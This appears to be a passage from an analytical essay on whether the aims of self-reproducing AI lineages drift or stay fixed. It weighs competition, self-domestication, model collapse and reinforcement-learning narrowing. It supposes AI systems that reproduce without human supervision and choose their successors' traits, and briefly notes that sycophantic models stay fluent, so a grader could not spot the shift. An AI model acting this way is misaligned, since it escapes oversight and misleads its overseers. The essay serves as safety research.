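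In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects selection among such populations to be much stronger than among humans today, because copies would multiply until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. He is unsure how varied digital minds would be, since cheap communication would make them more alike, but different groups might manage the transition to digital minds differently. He sees no reason for their natural rate of internal drift to differ much from ours if they inherit our mix of caution and admiration for cultural activists. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that market competition among AI systems could be strong enough to end cultural drift, unless people protected the systems from competition or forced them to follow human culture.

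Even if Hanson is right, competition would keep aims close to those that spread best. Those aims could be far from what the first generation wanted, and they could change whenever the environment changed.

Competition might prevent aims from ever becoming fixed. Suppose one lineage spends 5 per cent of its resources checking that its successors share its aims, and so multiplies by 1.9 each generation, while a less careful one doubles. If they start at the same size, the careful lineage makes up only about 9 per cent of the total after 45 generations. Lineages that tolerate changes in their successors' aims would then dominate, and their aims would keep varying. Careful systems could respond by copying their rivals' methods and postponing their own goals, but they would still need to ensure that their successors eventually returned to those goals.

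AI systems in a uniform population could also agree to restrain competition. *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to domestication, in which planners choose traits such as docility, and doubts that such selection would favour selfishness. It accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could compete in a truly Darwinian way. But systems with enough foresight might domesticate themselves by choosing their successors' traits.

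Competition between groups requires groups that differ, so it can't act on a single uniform population without rivals. Hanson's argument therefore predicts that such a population's aims will wander only if something else keeps changing them. If the population has rivals, its aims may stay fixed but still disappear because the population dies out.

### Failing before the aims settle

A lineage might also lose the ability to do its work before its aims become fixed. The test scores of Song and colleagues' code models fell by more than half over five rounds of training on 5,000 of their own programs. According to the sampling formula, drawing that many examples would remove only about 0.1 per cent of diversity over five rounds. A lineage that deteriorated this fast would fail long before random drift could fix its aims.

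Repairing the lineage with older weights or outside data could restore lost variants and allow its aims to change again. If a rival lineage replaced it instead, the aims of the wider population would change even though neither lineage's aims had. Hanson writes more generally that "maladaptive lineages go away".

Selection can narrow a lineage's aims much faster than sampling can, and if the grader also rewarded working code, the lineage could stay useful as its aims narrowed. Models often become less coherent as a trait grows, but sycophantic models stayed fluent, so a loss of coherence would not always reveal the change either.

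Competence can also shrink in ways the usual tests do not measure. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a run in which success on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On another set of problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. A population that judged successors by their average score would see only improvement. Lost competence therefore limits how long a badly deteriorating lineage can keep its aims, but it does not limit a lineage that narrows while continuing to do good work.

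### What remains of the rigidity argument

The rigidity argument fails as a general claim because new training examples can change what every member does, even if the members were identical beforehand. Uniform behaviour also does not show that aims are settled, since members may act differently in unfamiliar situations. Shared error, weak competition between groups and lost competence limit the rigidity argument without refuting it, because each depends on a change that begins elsewhere or on rivals that a uniform population may not have.

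The argument still holds for a closed loop that learns only by selecting among its ordinary outputs, in an environment where new situations no longer arise. Such a population could keep its aims for a very long time. But it would have to avoid training on unusual instructions or roles, and building successors with substantially new abilities would create situations that its old transcripts never covered.
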